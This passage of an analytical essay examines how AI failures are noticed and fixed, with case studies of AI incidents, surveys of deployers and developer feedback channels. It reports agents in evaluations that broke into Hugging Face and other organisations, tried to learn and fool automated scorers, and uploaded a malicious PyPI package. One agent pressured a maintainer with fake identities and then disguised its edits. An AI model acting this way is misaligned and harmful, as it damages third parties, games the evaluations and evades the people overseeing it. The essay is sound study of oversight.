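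Judging by the dates in OpenAI's later technical report, Hugging Face deserves much more of the credit for catching the break-in than OpenAI's first public account suggests. In that account, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* summarises, OpenAI said that its security team discovered the unusual activity, that Hugging Face detected and stopped it on its own systems, and that the two teams then connected. Readers could easily conclude from this that both companies caught the break-in at about the same time.

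| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents were probing its internal network | Investigated and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal software store, which then failed | Took the store offline, blocked some routes, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
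| 19 July | Something unusual was happening in its own research systems | Investigated and stopped the tests |
| 20 July | The agents' files contained Hugging Face credentials | Contacted Hugging Face and confirmed the link |

The alert of 19 July came six days after the activity at Hugging Face had ended, and it concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own computers. Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission, but the people in charge of incident response did not recognize the importance of this in early July. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. The engineers in von Hippel and Tyre's factory study often made the same kind of mistake.

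Each company had only part of the diagnosis. Hugging Face knew what the intruder had taken but not whose agents were responsible, while OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but not whom they had attacked. When OpenAI asked about the credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI might well have made the connection from the credentials anyway, but Hugging Face's records confirmed it within a day. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page account of the incident.

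Outside researchers then improved the explanation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The Decoder had reported that the agents' goal was to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that their main goal was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, so a check for such tasks might have removed much of the motive, while better protection for the answers would have removed little.

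The three spent six days on their inquiry at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, so the table of dates relies on OpenAI's account. The dates are fairly believable, since OpenAI would be unlikely to invent a timeline that makes it look this slow.

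Hugging Face fixed its own systems, and JFrog, which makes the software store that the agents had exploited, worked on patches with OpenAI. OpenAI removed the store from that research environment, shut down the family of research models and announced tighter isolation, closer monitoring and changes to training. It also found that the system prompt and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce how often a model tried to compromise the infrastructure around this test by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI therefore already had much of the protection in place around the models it sold, but had left it off for the test.

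### Break-ins that the victims had not noticed

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to look for similar failures. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments were connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that they were not.

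Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. This counts against the prediction that the people affected by a local failure will see it before the developer does. Anthropic had a complete record of its model's actions, whereas the organisations had only whatever traces the model left on their machines.

But Anthropic had held evidence of the earliest of the three incidents, from April, for about three months before bad news from another company prompted it to look. Its first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which it found in August while gathering records requested by outside researchers at METR. Anthropic then ran a much wider search of 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

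In one of the incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. PyPI contained part of the damage without knowing the cause, because its automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 systems had run it.

On 30 July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, after researchers had replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real did little to change the behaviour of one model, Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

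The diagnosis affects who can repair the failure. Irregular could have closed an open internet connection, but only Anthropic can retrain Claude to be less reckless. Anyone who had classified the incidents from the July announcement would have recorded a mistake in the test environment and left out the model.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes stronger isolation, rules for outside testers, and a classifier that blocks attempts to break out of a test and alerts a person. The rules include telling a model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet, and confirming that every task has a solution. Anthropic has also added tests for recklessness before release. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the old incidents, one type, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning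 led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated.

### A government test that reached real people

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar failure days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* says that between 25 and 28 July agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had switched off the developers' filters.

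AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, since AISI had no monitoring of the test itself. AISI has since begun adding test monitoring, tighter limits on internet access, and checks that tasks are solvable.

People outside AISI had already become suspicious. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. After someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so it must still have been running at the time. The people on the project could see that the code was bad, but they had no way to know that it came from an AI model in a government test, and they could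 not have stopped the test if they had known.

### Coding the six cases

The table treats a failure as noticed when somebody recognised it as serious, and counts Anthropic's four break-ins as one case.

| Case | Who noticed | Who diagnosed it | Who repaired it | How long it took | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Users, after vague doubts among OpenAI's testers | OpenAI | OpenAI | 3 days to the first repair | Model, system prompt, release checks |
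| Replit | A customer | The customer and Replit | Replit; the customer recovered the data | 3 days to the announcement | Software around the model |
| Copilot | Aim Security | Aim Security and Microsoft | Microsoft | Months | Microsoft's own service |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, OpenAI, then METR and Redwood | Hugging Face, OpenAI, JFrog | Under a week at Hugging Face, 9 days at OpenAI | Research model withdrawn, surrounding software, testing practice |
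| Claude's break-ins | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with rules for its testers | Up to 7 months to notice | Training, surrounding software, testing practice |
| AISI's test | People on the software project, then AISI | AISI | AISI | 3 days | Surrounding software, testing practice |

Someone outside the company that supplied the system noticed the failure first in five of the six cases. That number falls to three if a vague or neglected warning counts as noticing, because OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o and its staff had seen agents misbehaving weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Counting Claude's four break-ins separately brings the total to nine cases, and the supplier noticed first in four of those.

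The answer to who repaired the failures depends much less on how one counts than the answer to who noticed them. In all six cases, the organisation that ran the failing system made the lasting repair, whoever had noticed the problem. Outsiders repaired only what belonged to them, as Lemkin did with his data and Hugging Face with its servers. Replit and Microsoft, which deploy other companies' models, made repairs that protected all their customers, so developers are not the only ones who fix failures. As far as the public accounts show, though, only OpenAI and Anthropic changed or withdrew a model.

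Six cases are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole field, and these six aren't independent. Three began in tests of hacking ability within a few months of each other, and one disclosure led directly to another. Ordinary deployers also have no opportunity to find or fix anything in such tests. None of the six cases took place in a hospital, a bank or a government benefits office.

### Failures and repairs that never become incidents

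Publicity strongly affects which failures get recorded, and perhaps how fast a supplier reacts. Lemkin had an audience, and Replit's chief executive answered him within days. In the forum thread where users discussed separate databases, another customer, whose app wouldn't update properly, reported writing to Replit's support three or four times in more than two weeks without a reply. That problem was different and less dramatic, and it is unlikely to appear in any incident database.

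Near misses are even harder to find. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically. OpenAI's trouble in May and June would probably have stayed private if the same agents had not later attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another case, disclosed a day earlier, in which OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. New legal duties to report incidents may reveal more of the serious ones.

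Developers also make repairs that outsiders hear about late or never. In February 2026 Anthropic threw away three days of training on one model after seeing signs that it was learning to cheat its reward system. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as this. It disclosed both only on 31 August, as background to the break-ins. A count of incidents would include the four failures that reached other people's computers but not the ones Anthropic caught in time, so it would make the developer look worse at discovery than it is.

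The same bias affects deployers, probably more strongly, because they have less reason to publish. The Replit user who separated the databases in January 2025 had solved the problem that later caused Lemkin to lose his data. We know this only because the user had asked for help on a public forum and came back to post the answer. If a company made the same change and told nobody, it would have no incident to report, and researchers would probably learn of the fix only by interviewing its staff.

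## Surveys and interviews with organisations that deploy AI

Researchers have begun asking deployers what they do about AI failures. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people who build software on models that someone else trained, and analysed 16 of the interviews. They then surveyed another 86 people and compared the answers with 874 records from the AI Incident Database.

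Gao and colleagues recruited most of their interviewees through Hugging Face, and several had fine-tuned a model, which means training it further on their own data. These interviewees often had more control over the model than a company that pays to use Claude or GPT.

### What deployers do and what they leave to others

Testing was the most common safety practice. Of the 16 interviewees, 14 tested for failures, and 11 described adjusting the model or the system until the results were acceptable. The quality of the testing varied a lot. One person picked questions at random and read the answers, while others combined automatic scoring with human review. Another admitted covering only the problems they could already see.

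Some remedies relied on knowledge that the model's developer probably lacked. One team building speech recognition for children in rural areas worked with local organisations to record regional accents, then trained the model on the recordings. An interviewee whose software handled bank customers' data masked personal details before training. These cases fit von Hippel's account of sticky information, since a distant developer would have found it expensive to learn about the accents. Other deployers used ready-made remedies. One ran Llama Guard, Meta's free classifier, on the model's output.

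Half of the interviewees left some of the work to the company that supplied their model, data or services. One observed that many people choose Meta's models and said, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side." Only five had looked into a model's known risks before using it, and three had examined the data behind it.

This trust may be reasonable, because a deployer can't check training data that the developer hasn't described. In the survey, poor documentation and a shortage of staff tied as the most serious obstacles, and 87% agreed that the difficulty of seeing how a model works was a problem.

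### Which problems they overlook

Gao and colleagues sorted the interviewees' worries into types, asked the survey respondents to rate the importance of each type from 1 to 5, and labelled the incidents with the same types. The table leaves out two minor types, and an incident can count under more than one type.

| Problem | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average importance in the survey | Share of incidents |
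|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable behaviour | 8 | 4.27 | 50% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 31% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 28% |
| Problems in fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 8% |
| Private data leaking from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that deployers pay too little attention to misuse, which includes relying on a system for decisions it can't make well. In one type of incident, an employer let software choose whom to dismiss without anyone checking. The importance ratings are weak support for their conclusion. Respondents rated misuse lowest, but only 0.03 points below harmful output, and 81% still called it very or extremely important. The testing that respondents reported is better evidence. On a four-point scale of how regularly they tested for failures, they averaged 3.22 for the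 model's own behaviour and 2.94 for misuse, a moderate difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

The low incident figures for data problems don't mean that deployers worry too much about them. Journalists can see a biased answer but rarely the training data that caused it, so a data problem would appear in the table as harmful output. The incidents also came from other people's systems, including self-driving cars, which few respondents were building.

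A more worrying gap is in how deployers hear about failures. Collecting users' feedback was the least regular practice in the survey, and about 13% of respondents never did it. Several open-source maintainers released their software "as is" and rarely read users' feedback afterwards. Some considered feedback somebody else's job. A deployer that doesn't collect complaints may never learn that its own product has a problem like GPT-4o's flattery.

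### How organisations supervise their agents

The most complete survey of deployed AI agents is *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 systems and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of which were about agents in regular use or on trial.

In the survey, 68% of these agents could take at most ten steps before they needed a person's input, and 47% could take at most four. People checked the output of 74% of the agents, and a second model evaluated the output of 52%, often alongside a person. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) and relied on methods such as user feedback and comparisons between versions.

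Those percentages are less reliable than the survey's size of 306 people suggests, because every question was optional. Sixty people answered the question about steps, and 31 answered the one about checking. With 31 answers, sampling error alone means the true figure for human checks could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

The wording of the questions also limits what the figures show. Pan and colleagues asked how many steps an agent could take before it required input, and an agent with a simple job might finish in four. Some interviewees set limits deliberately, but the 68% must include agents that stop early for other reasons. The question about checking concerned confidence in the output's quality, so a nurse correcting an insurance form would count as much as an engineer looking for dangerous commands. The figures are also a year old, and agents can now work alone for much longer.

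The interviews give more detail about safety. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of those agents diagnoses faults in a company's computer systems and proposes a repair, but an engineer has to carry it out. Three teams confined agents to a copy of the real system. One team put a layer of its own software between the agent and the company's tools, and another gave each agent the same permissions as the person using it, although the agents could sometimes get around those limits. All of these fixes are outside the model, where we would expect deployers to work based on the theory of user innovation.

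Developers' fixes can also spread more slowly when deployers depend on a particular model. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that they kept an older model running because a newer one could break the agent they had built around it. If the newer model resists prompt injection better, those teams' customers don't benefit.

A developer can also change a model without the deployer doing anything. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 people who build agents for software engineering and a survey of 80 more. It describes a "change nothing, change everything" effect, in which an update by the model's supplier alters how an agent plans and uses tools, even though the team has not changed its own code or prompts. A deployer therefore needs to repeat its tests even when it has changed nothing. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at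 large technology companies and five helped to train models, so these are partly developers' views.

### What people say and what they do

None of these researchers watched deployers at work, and what people recommend can be very different from what they do. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of staff who monitor organisations' computers for attacks, provides the clearest evidence of this. Nearly all of them favoured giving a model relevant documents to answer from, to guard against invented answers and over-reliance, but only one reported using this method. Some proposed fine-tuning, but nobody had done it. Those who recommended keeping the model on their own machines to prevent leaks were using commercial cloud services.

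They may have had good reasons, such as cost or an employer's decision. But a survey that asked only which safeguards they believed in would have made their practices look much better than they were. Gao and colleagues reduced this problem by asking how regularly people used each safeguard, but respondents could still exaggerate.

The people who answer are also unusual. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 Hugging Face users and interviewed 13 of them (under 2%) and five people they already knew. They recruited their survey respondents on Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Pan and colleagues recruited through events, an online course and their own networks. Their main results leave out agents that companies had abandoned, perhaps because those agents were unsafe. All these biases probably make deployers look more careful than they are.

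Surveys by companies with something to sell need even more caution. Sinch, which sells messaging services to businesses, surveyed 2,527 decision-makers in 2026 and reported that 74% of organisations with AI agents talking to customers had shut one down or gone back to an earlier version. Among organisations with the most developed oversight, the figure was 81%. This may be because better oversight reveals more failures, or because organisations with ambitious projects have both more oversight and more that can go wrong. These figures don't show who found the problems or whether anyone solved them.

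### Nobody asked where the fixes came from

None of the 47 questions in Pan and colleagues' questionnaire asks whether a deployer invented a safeguard, copied it or got it from a supplier, which would be the most useful question for tracing safety fixes. The closest ones ask whether a team used a public framework (ready-made software for building agents) and how it wrote its agents' standing instructions.

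The interviews and the survey conflict on frameworks. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams had built their own software for running the agent, whereas about 61% of the survey respondents who answered the question used a framework. A team that builds something in-house also hasn't necessarily invented it. Programmers restricted software to read-only access long before there were AI agents, so a team that writes its own read-only restriction is mostly applying an old idea to agents.

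The standing instructions are more promising. People wrote them by hand, or with a model's help, for 79% of the agents. According to the interviewees, the longest ones often grew over time as teams added guardrails and exceptions. Many of these additions may be small local fixes made after something went wrong, which outsiders would have almost no way of seeing.

Pan and colleagues also didn't ask whether anyone had reported a problem to the model's developer, and Gao and colleagues don't include reporting in their list of practices. These surveys therefore can't show whether developers hear about the failures that deployers find, or whether deployers simply work around them.

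A better survey would ask about one event instead of general habits. Each respondent would describe their system's last serious failure: who noticed it, what they changed, where they got the idea, whether they told the supplier and what the supplier did. People remember a recent event better than a habit, and researchers could ask to see the change. The interview would have to take place within weeks of the failure because people forget minor improvements.

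### Should every deployer have safety skill?

Some people who work on AI risk think safety specialists should mostly work for developers, because developers build the dangerous technology. The opposing argument is that every organisation that deploys AI needs someone with the skill to judge it and the authority to switch it off.

Supporters of that view point to older industries. Boeing and Airbus build aircraft, but international rules also require airlines to run their own safety management systems. A drug company can't test a medicine on every kind of patient or with every other drug, so hospitals watch for side effects and report them. In 2011, American regulators told banks to have independent staff challenge the financial models the banks relied on, including those bought from vendors.

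These rules are based on the idea that much of the danger arises in use. The same model can be harmless when it drafts letters and dangerous when it decides which patients a doctor sees first. Working habits also change. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial accidents, argued in 1997 that pressure to save money and effort gradually pushes organisations towards unsafe practices. A developer is unlikely to notice if hospital staff stop reading the model's suggestions before approving them.

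The comparison with aviation is imperfect because an airline's mechanics can open an engine and follow the manufacturer's manual, whereas a deployer of a closed model can't inspect it and often has poor documentation. The deployer's skilled staff will therefore achieve less.

Developers also have advantages that deployers lack. Some defences, such as Anthropic's probe for jailbreaks, need access to the model's internal activity. A developer can also look for attacks across all its customers. If an attacker tries a new trick once on each of 1,000 companies, each company sees one odd message, but the developer could see all 1,000. Safeguards against the worst kinds of misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, have to be in the model or the developer's own service, because safeguards at 999 deployers are of little use if the attacker can go to the thousandth.

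These are good reasons for some specialists to work at developers, but a hospital may still need someone who understands how its system fails. The amount of skill needed could depend on the stakes. A tool that helps ten employees write letters might need a few hours of one person's time, while a system that decides a million loan applications would justify a separate team. Money is the obvious difficulty, since 83% of Gao and colleagues' respondents said that a lack of staff made failures harder to deal with.

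### Having the skill and originating the fix

Every deployer may need safety skill, but that doesn't mean deployers originate most safety fixes. In aviation and medicine, there is a case for skilled operators, but the maker still does much of the redesign. An airline's mechanics may be the first to find a crack, but the manufacturer will often design the repair, and a regulator can order every airline to make it. A hospital can change how it prescribes a drug as soon as it suspects a side effect, but it can't change the drug itself.

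People without special safety training can also devise a fix, as the Replit customer who separated two databases did. An expert at a bank can do the job well without designing anything, by spotting a faulty model, stopping it and asking the supplier to repair it. The bank then depends on its report reaching someone at the developer who can act on it.

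## How developers learn from the field

A deployer's report can get lost at many points before it leads to a change in the model. In an invented example, a software company builds an assistant on a rented model, and a hospital uses it to summarise letters about patients. A pharmacist notices that one summary gives a dose of 50 milligrams, a thousand times the 50 micrograms in the letter.

The pharmacist can correct the summary in ten seconds, but filling in a form to report the error takes ten minutes. The form goes to the hospital's IT staff, who may pass it to the software company, which may pass it to the developer. As Gao and colleagues found, some deployers never collect users' feedback, so some reports would not reach the developer.

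Somebody at the developer then has to sort the report. A report of a wrong dose could look like a routine accuracy complaint, or like the software company's problem. Formal programmes face the same difficulty. Two teams at OpenAI sort reports to its Safety Bug Bounty and may move a report to the separate security programme, depending on its scope and who owns the problem.

Next, an engineer tries to reproduce the failure. If it happens in one summary in 200, testing 20 letters gives about a 10% chance of seeing it, and a 95% chance requires about 600 letters. The hospital can't send the original letter because it contains a patient's details, so the engineer makes letters up. If the hospital's scanner misreads the Greek letter μ, which its old template uses to abbreviate micrograms, but the engineer's letters all use "mcg", the engineer would find nothing wrong, much like the machine designers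 who had tested their camera only on green circuit boards.

If someone finds the cause, there may be several remedies. The developer could train the model on more prescriptions, the software company could check every dose against the original letter, or the hospital could tell staff to take doses only from the letter. The software company's check is probably the quickest. But if the model is at fault and the software company works around the problem without reporting it, hospitals that use other companies' assistants built on the same model remain exposed to the error.

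Whoever makes the change has to test that it works and doesn't turn a correct 50 milligrams into micrograms. Releasing a better model then helps only the deployers that switch to it, and Pan and colleagues found that some keep an older model for fear of breaking their agents. Even a perfect fix doesn't remove the wrong doses already in patients' records. Hospitals can correct those only if someone tells them which summaries to check, and a developer that has already fixed its model may not think to tell them.

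A problem that users notice goes through seven steps: report, sorting, reproduction, choice of remedy, test, release and notice to others. If 80% of real problems made it through each step, about 21% would make it through all seven. A developer could therefore be fairly good at every step and still lose most of the problems users notice.

### What each channel carries

Developers don't depend on reports alone. The table compares the main ways they can learn about failures and remedies.

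| Channel | What it carries | Whom it misses | Evidence that it leads to fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback buttons and support tickets | A reaction to an answer, or an account of a failure | People who don't notice the error or simply work around it | Good for widespread, visible failures |
| Analysis of usage data | Patterns across many conversations | People with rare problems, and customers whose data the developer may not keep | Good for the developer's own filters and defaults |
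| Flaw reports | A specific failure, often with a way to reproduce it | People who lack time or technical skill, or fear punishment | Good for security flaws, weak for other failures |
| Assessors inside the developer | Weaknesses in training, testing and monitoring | Most deployers and users | Some repairs after one early exercise |
| Configurable tools | A deployer's own remedy, if the deployer shares it | Deployers without programmers | Good for local fixes, weak for changes by the developer |
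| Open-source work | A working design | Anyone who doesn't publish | A few well-documented cases |

Feedback buttons are the easiest channel to use but provide the least information. A doctor who hadn't read the original letter might give the incorrect summary a thumbs-up because it was short and clear. Ratings similarly misled OpenAI about GPT-4o's flattery. Support tickets provide more detail, but someone has to read them.

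### Patterns in usage data

Developers can also look for problems that nobody has reported, but reading customers' conversations would invade their privacy. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described Clio, Anthropic's system for studying conversations with less intrusion. A model notes the subject of each conversation, and software groups conversations on similar subjects. A model then summarizes each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio discards groups that are too small, and analysts see summaries of the rest. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the known mix of subjects with 94% accuracy.

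Clio revealed a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. Each conversation looked harmless, so the network could be detected only from the pattern across them. Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's existing filters, which sometimes missed harmful material when a user asked Claude to translate it, and wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their own CVs. Users were unlikely to report the missed translations, because they had got what they wanted.

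The privacy rules make Clio less useful for detecting local failures. If analysts saw only groups with at least 1,000 users, they would miss a problem affecting 400 pharmacists. Usage data may also lack the fact needed to explain a failure. If the hospital's scanner had misread the μ before the text reached the model, the developer's records would show an accurate summary of a letter that already contained the error.

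Researchers at Google have since tried to provide a firmer guarantee than Clio, which relies on a model following instructions. Liu and colleagues' *Urania* (2025) uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. This puts a mathematical limit on what the results can reveal about that person, but it also loses detail, mostly on rare subjects.

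Anthropic's later studies of Claude Code are the strongest evidence that usage data can change a product, since Anthropic used the high approval rate for permission prompts as part of its case for auto mode. But Anthropic had chosen what to study, and usage data is probably better for testing a suspicion about a product than for revealing a kind of harm that nobody at the company has considered.

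### Flaw reports and legal protection

Someone who finds a flaw can describe details missing from usage data, but may not know where to send the report or whether testing the system was allowed. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that the reporting of AI flaws lags far behind that of security flaws in ordinary software. They propose a standard report form, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect people who report them, and a shared body to pass reports to everyone affected.

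A shared body matters because an attack that beats one developer's model often works on others, as the prompt injection contest showed. Someone who reports the flaw to only one company leaves the others exposed, and few people will report it to each company separately. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. This helps members, but smaller developers and deployers also need that information.

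Researchers have reason to fear punishment for testing AI systems. Many developers' terms forbid people to bypass safeguards, which testers often need to do. The artist Reid Southen lost access to the image generator Midjourney while testing whether it reproduced scenes from films. His test concerned copyright, but a company could treat safety tests the same way. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account, and it's unclear whether it covers tests for problems like racial bias.

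Longpre and colleagues therefore want companies to offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish people who follow published rules for testing. The rules can require testers to report promptly, leave other people's data alone and avoid real harm, which would exclude most criminals posing as researchers. Account bans are harder to solve, because an automated system can detect a forbidden request but not the reason for it. Companies could register testers in advance or let an independent body hear appeals. Registration would do little for a pharmacist who finds a flaw by accident, but someone who hasn't tried to break anything is less likely to need protection.

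Most of the evidence that reports lead to fixes comes from security flaws. Microsoft repaired Copilot after Aim Security's report, and Anthropic redesigned its classifiers after outsiders had defeated them. In both cases, engineers could repeat a demonstration of the flaw. A report that a model gives slightly worse medical advice to older patients might describe a more serious problem, but confirming it would take many conversations, and fixing it might take a new training run.

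### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside researchers can learn more if they work inside the developer. Until recently, they mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Safety also depends on facts about a company's procedures that nobody can check by questioning a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover everything its agents do.

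An exercise at Anthropic is direct evidence that this can lead to fixes. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reported in March that testing Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents had uncovered several new weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed. METR thought none of the weaknesses severely undermined Anthropic's main safety claims.

Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face would be an unusual assessor because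 it has been the victim of an AI developer's failure.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and has to approve its staff. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

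Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the limits could hide problems. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks those conversations matter because employees can tell assessors what the assessors have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

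The criticism is fair, particularly because OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had said that outsiders help protect against blind spots. Assessors are less likely to find a blind spot if they can see only what the company has selected. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish which requests OpenAI refused, so readers will at least learn what it couldn't examine.

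Confidentiality terms limit what the public can learn from these assessments. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Anthropic's terms for a later assessment were somewhat better. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic still removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, but METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose the removals and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

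Transluce can disclose whether redactions affected its conclusions, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

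These restrictions needn't prevent a fix, since the developer sees the findings in full, but they make it hard for outsiders to check whether the fix worked and for other developers to learn from it. A delay before publication is easier to defend. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems first, which is normal for security flaws.

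Goodfire's assignment deals most directly with fixes. Its staff will study how models work internally during training, and OpenAI's researchers will use the results to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, but it can still make a model safer. None of the four assignments focuses on failures in hospitals, banks or other deployers, so the programme may greatly improve OpenAI's knowledge of its own models without adding much local knowledge.

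### Remedies that deployers and programmers have already built

Developers can learn from the fixes deployers make as well as from failures. Hooks and other configurable tools let deployers act on their local knowledge, as von Hippel's toolkits do. But a deployer can write a useful hook without telling anyone, so a developer that wants to learn from these tools has to make sharing easy, for instance through a public catalogue. The developer could then see which protections many people install and consider building them into the product.

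Copying an open-source design is easier because its author has already explained it. Chrome's engineers credited Willison's two-model idea, and Meta credited his lethal trifecta. Developers can also buy the company behind a tool. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would acquire the company behind Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing AI applications. Ian Webster started Promptfoo while building AI products at Discord, a chat service, and later founded the company around it. He began as a user in von Hippel's sense and had become a supplier by the time of the sale. Buying the company also brought in people who knew why the tool worked as it did, which OpenAI could not have learned simply by copying the code.

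Few cases are this clear. Developers often don't say where an idea came from, as with Anthropic's Git checks, and they have little reason to. Crediting an outside script in a release note might please its author, but it could also raise questions about payment or ownership.

### Looking for lead users

A developer can seek out lead users without waiting for them to publish. In the lead-user method, a team first chooses a market and identifies an important trend in it. The team then looks for people far ahead on that trend, including people in other fields with a similar but more extreme problem, and brings some of them together to work on new product ideas.

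Lead users are rare, so surveying thousands of ordinary customers is an expensive way to find them. *Searching for Lead User Innovations*, a chapter of von Hippel's *Democratizing Innovation*, recommends "pyramiding", in which a team asks someone with a strong interest in the problem to name a person who knows more about it, then asks that person the same question. In experiments, pyramiding was much more efficient than mass screening under many conditions. Mary Sonnack, a scientist at the manufacturer 3M, and the psychologist Joan Churchill turned the method into a practical industrial process.

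The method's best-known trial was also at 3M. *Performance Assessment of the Lead User Idea-Generation Process for New Product Development* (Lilien, Morrison and colleagues, 2002) compared ideas that five 3M divisions had funded over the same period. Five ideas came from lead-user projects and 42 from the company's usual methods. Forecast annual sales in the fifth year, adjusted for past forecasting errors, averaged $146 million for the lead-user ideas and $18 million for the others. All five lead-user ideas were for major new product lines, compared with one of the other 42.

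Luck is unlikely to explain this. If six of 47 ideas were major product lines and someone picked five ideas at random, the chance that all five would be major is about one in 256,000. Bias is a more serious concern, because 3M did not assign teams to the two methods at random. The lead-user teams were looking for breakthroughs, while many of the others probably wanted modest improvements, so the trial may have partly compared levels of ambition. It also measured forecasts instead of actual sales and left out ideas that 3M had declined to fund. Two of the researchers, Sonnack and von Hippel, had helped develop the lead-user method.

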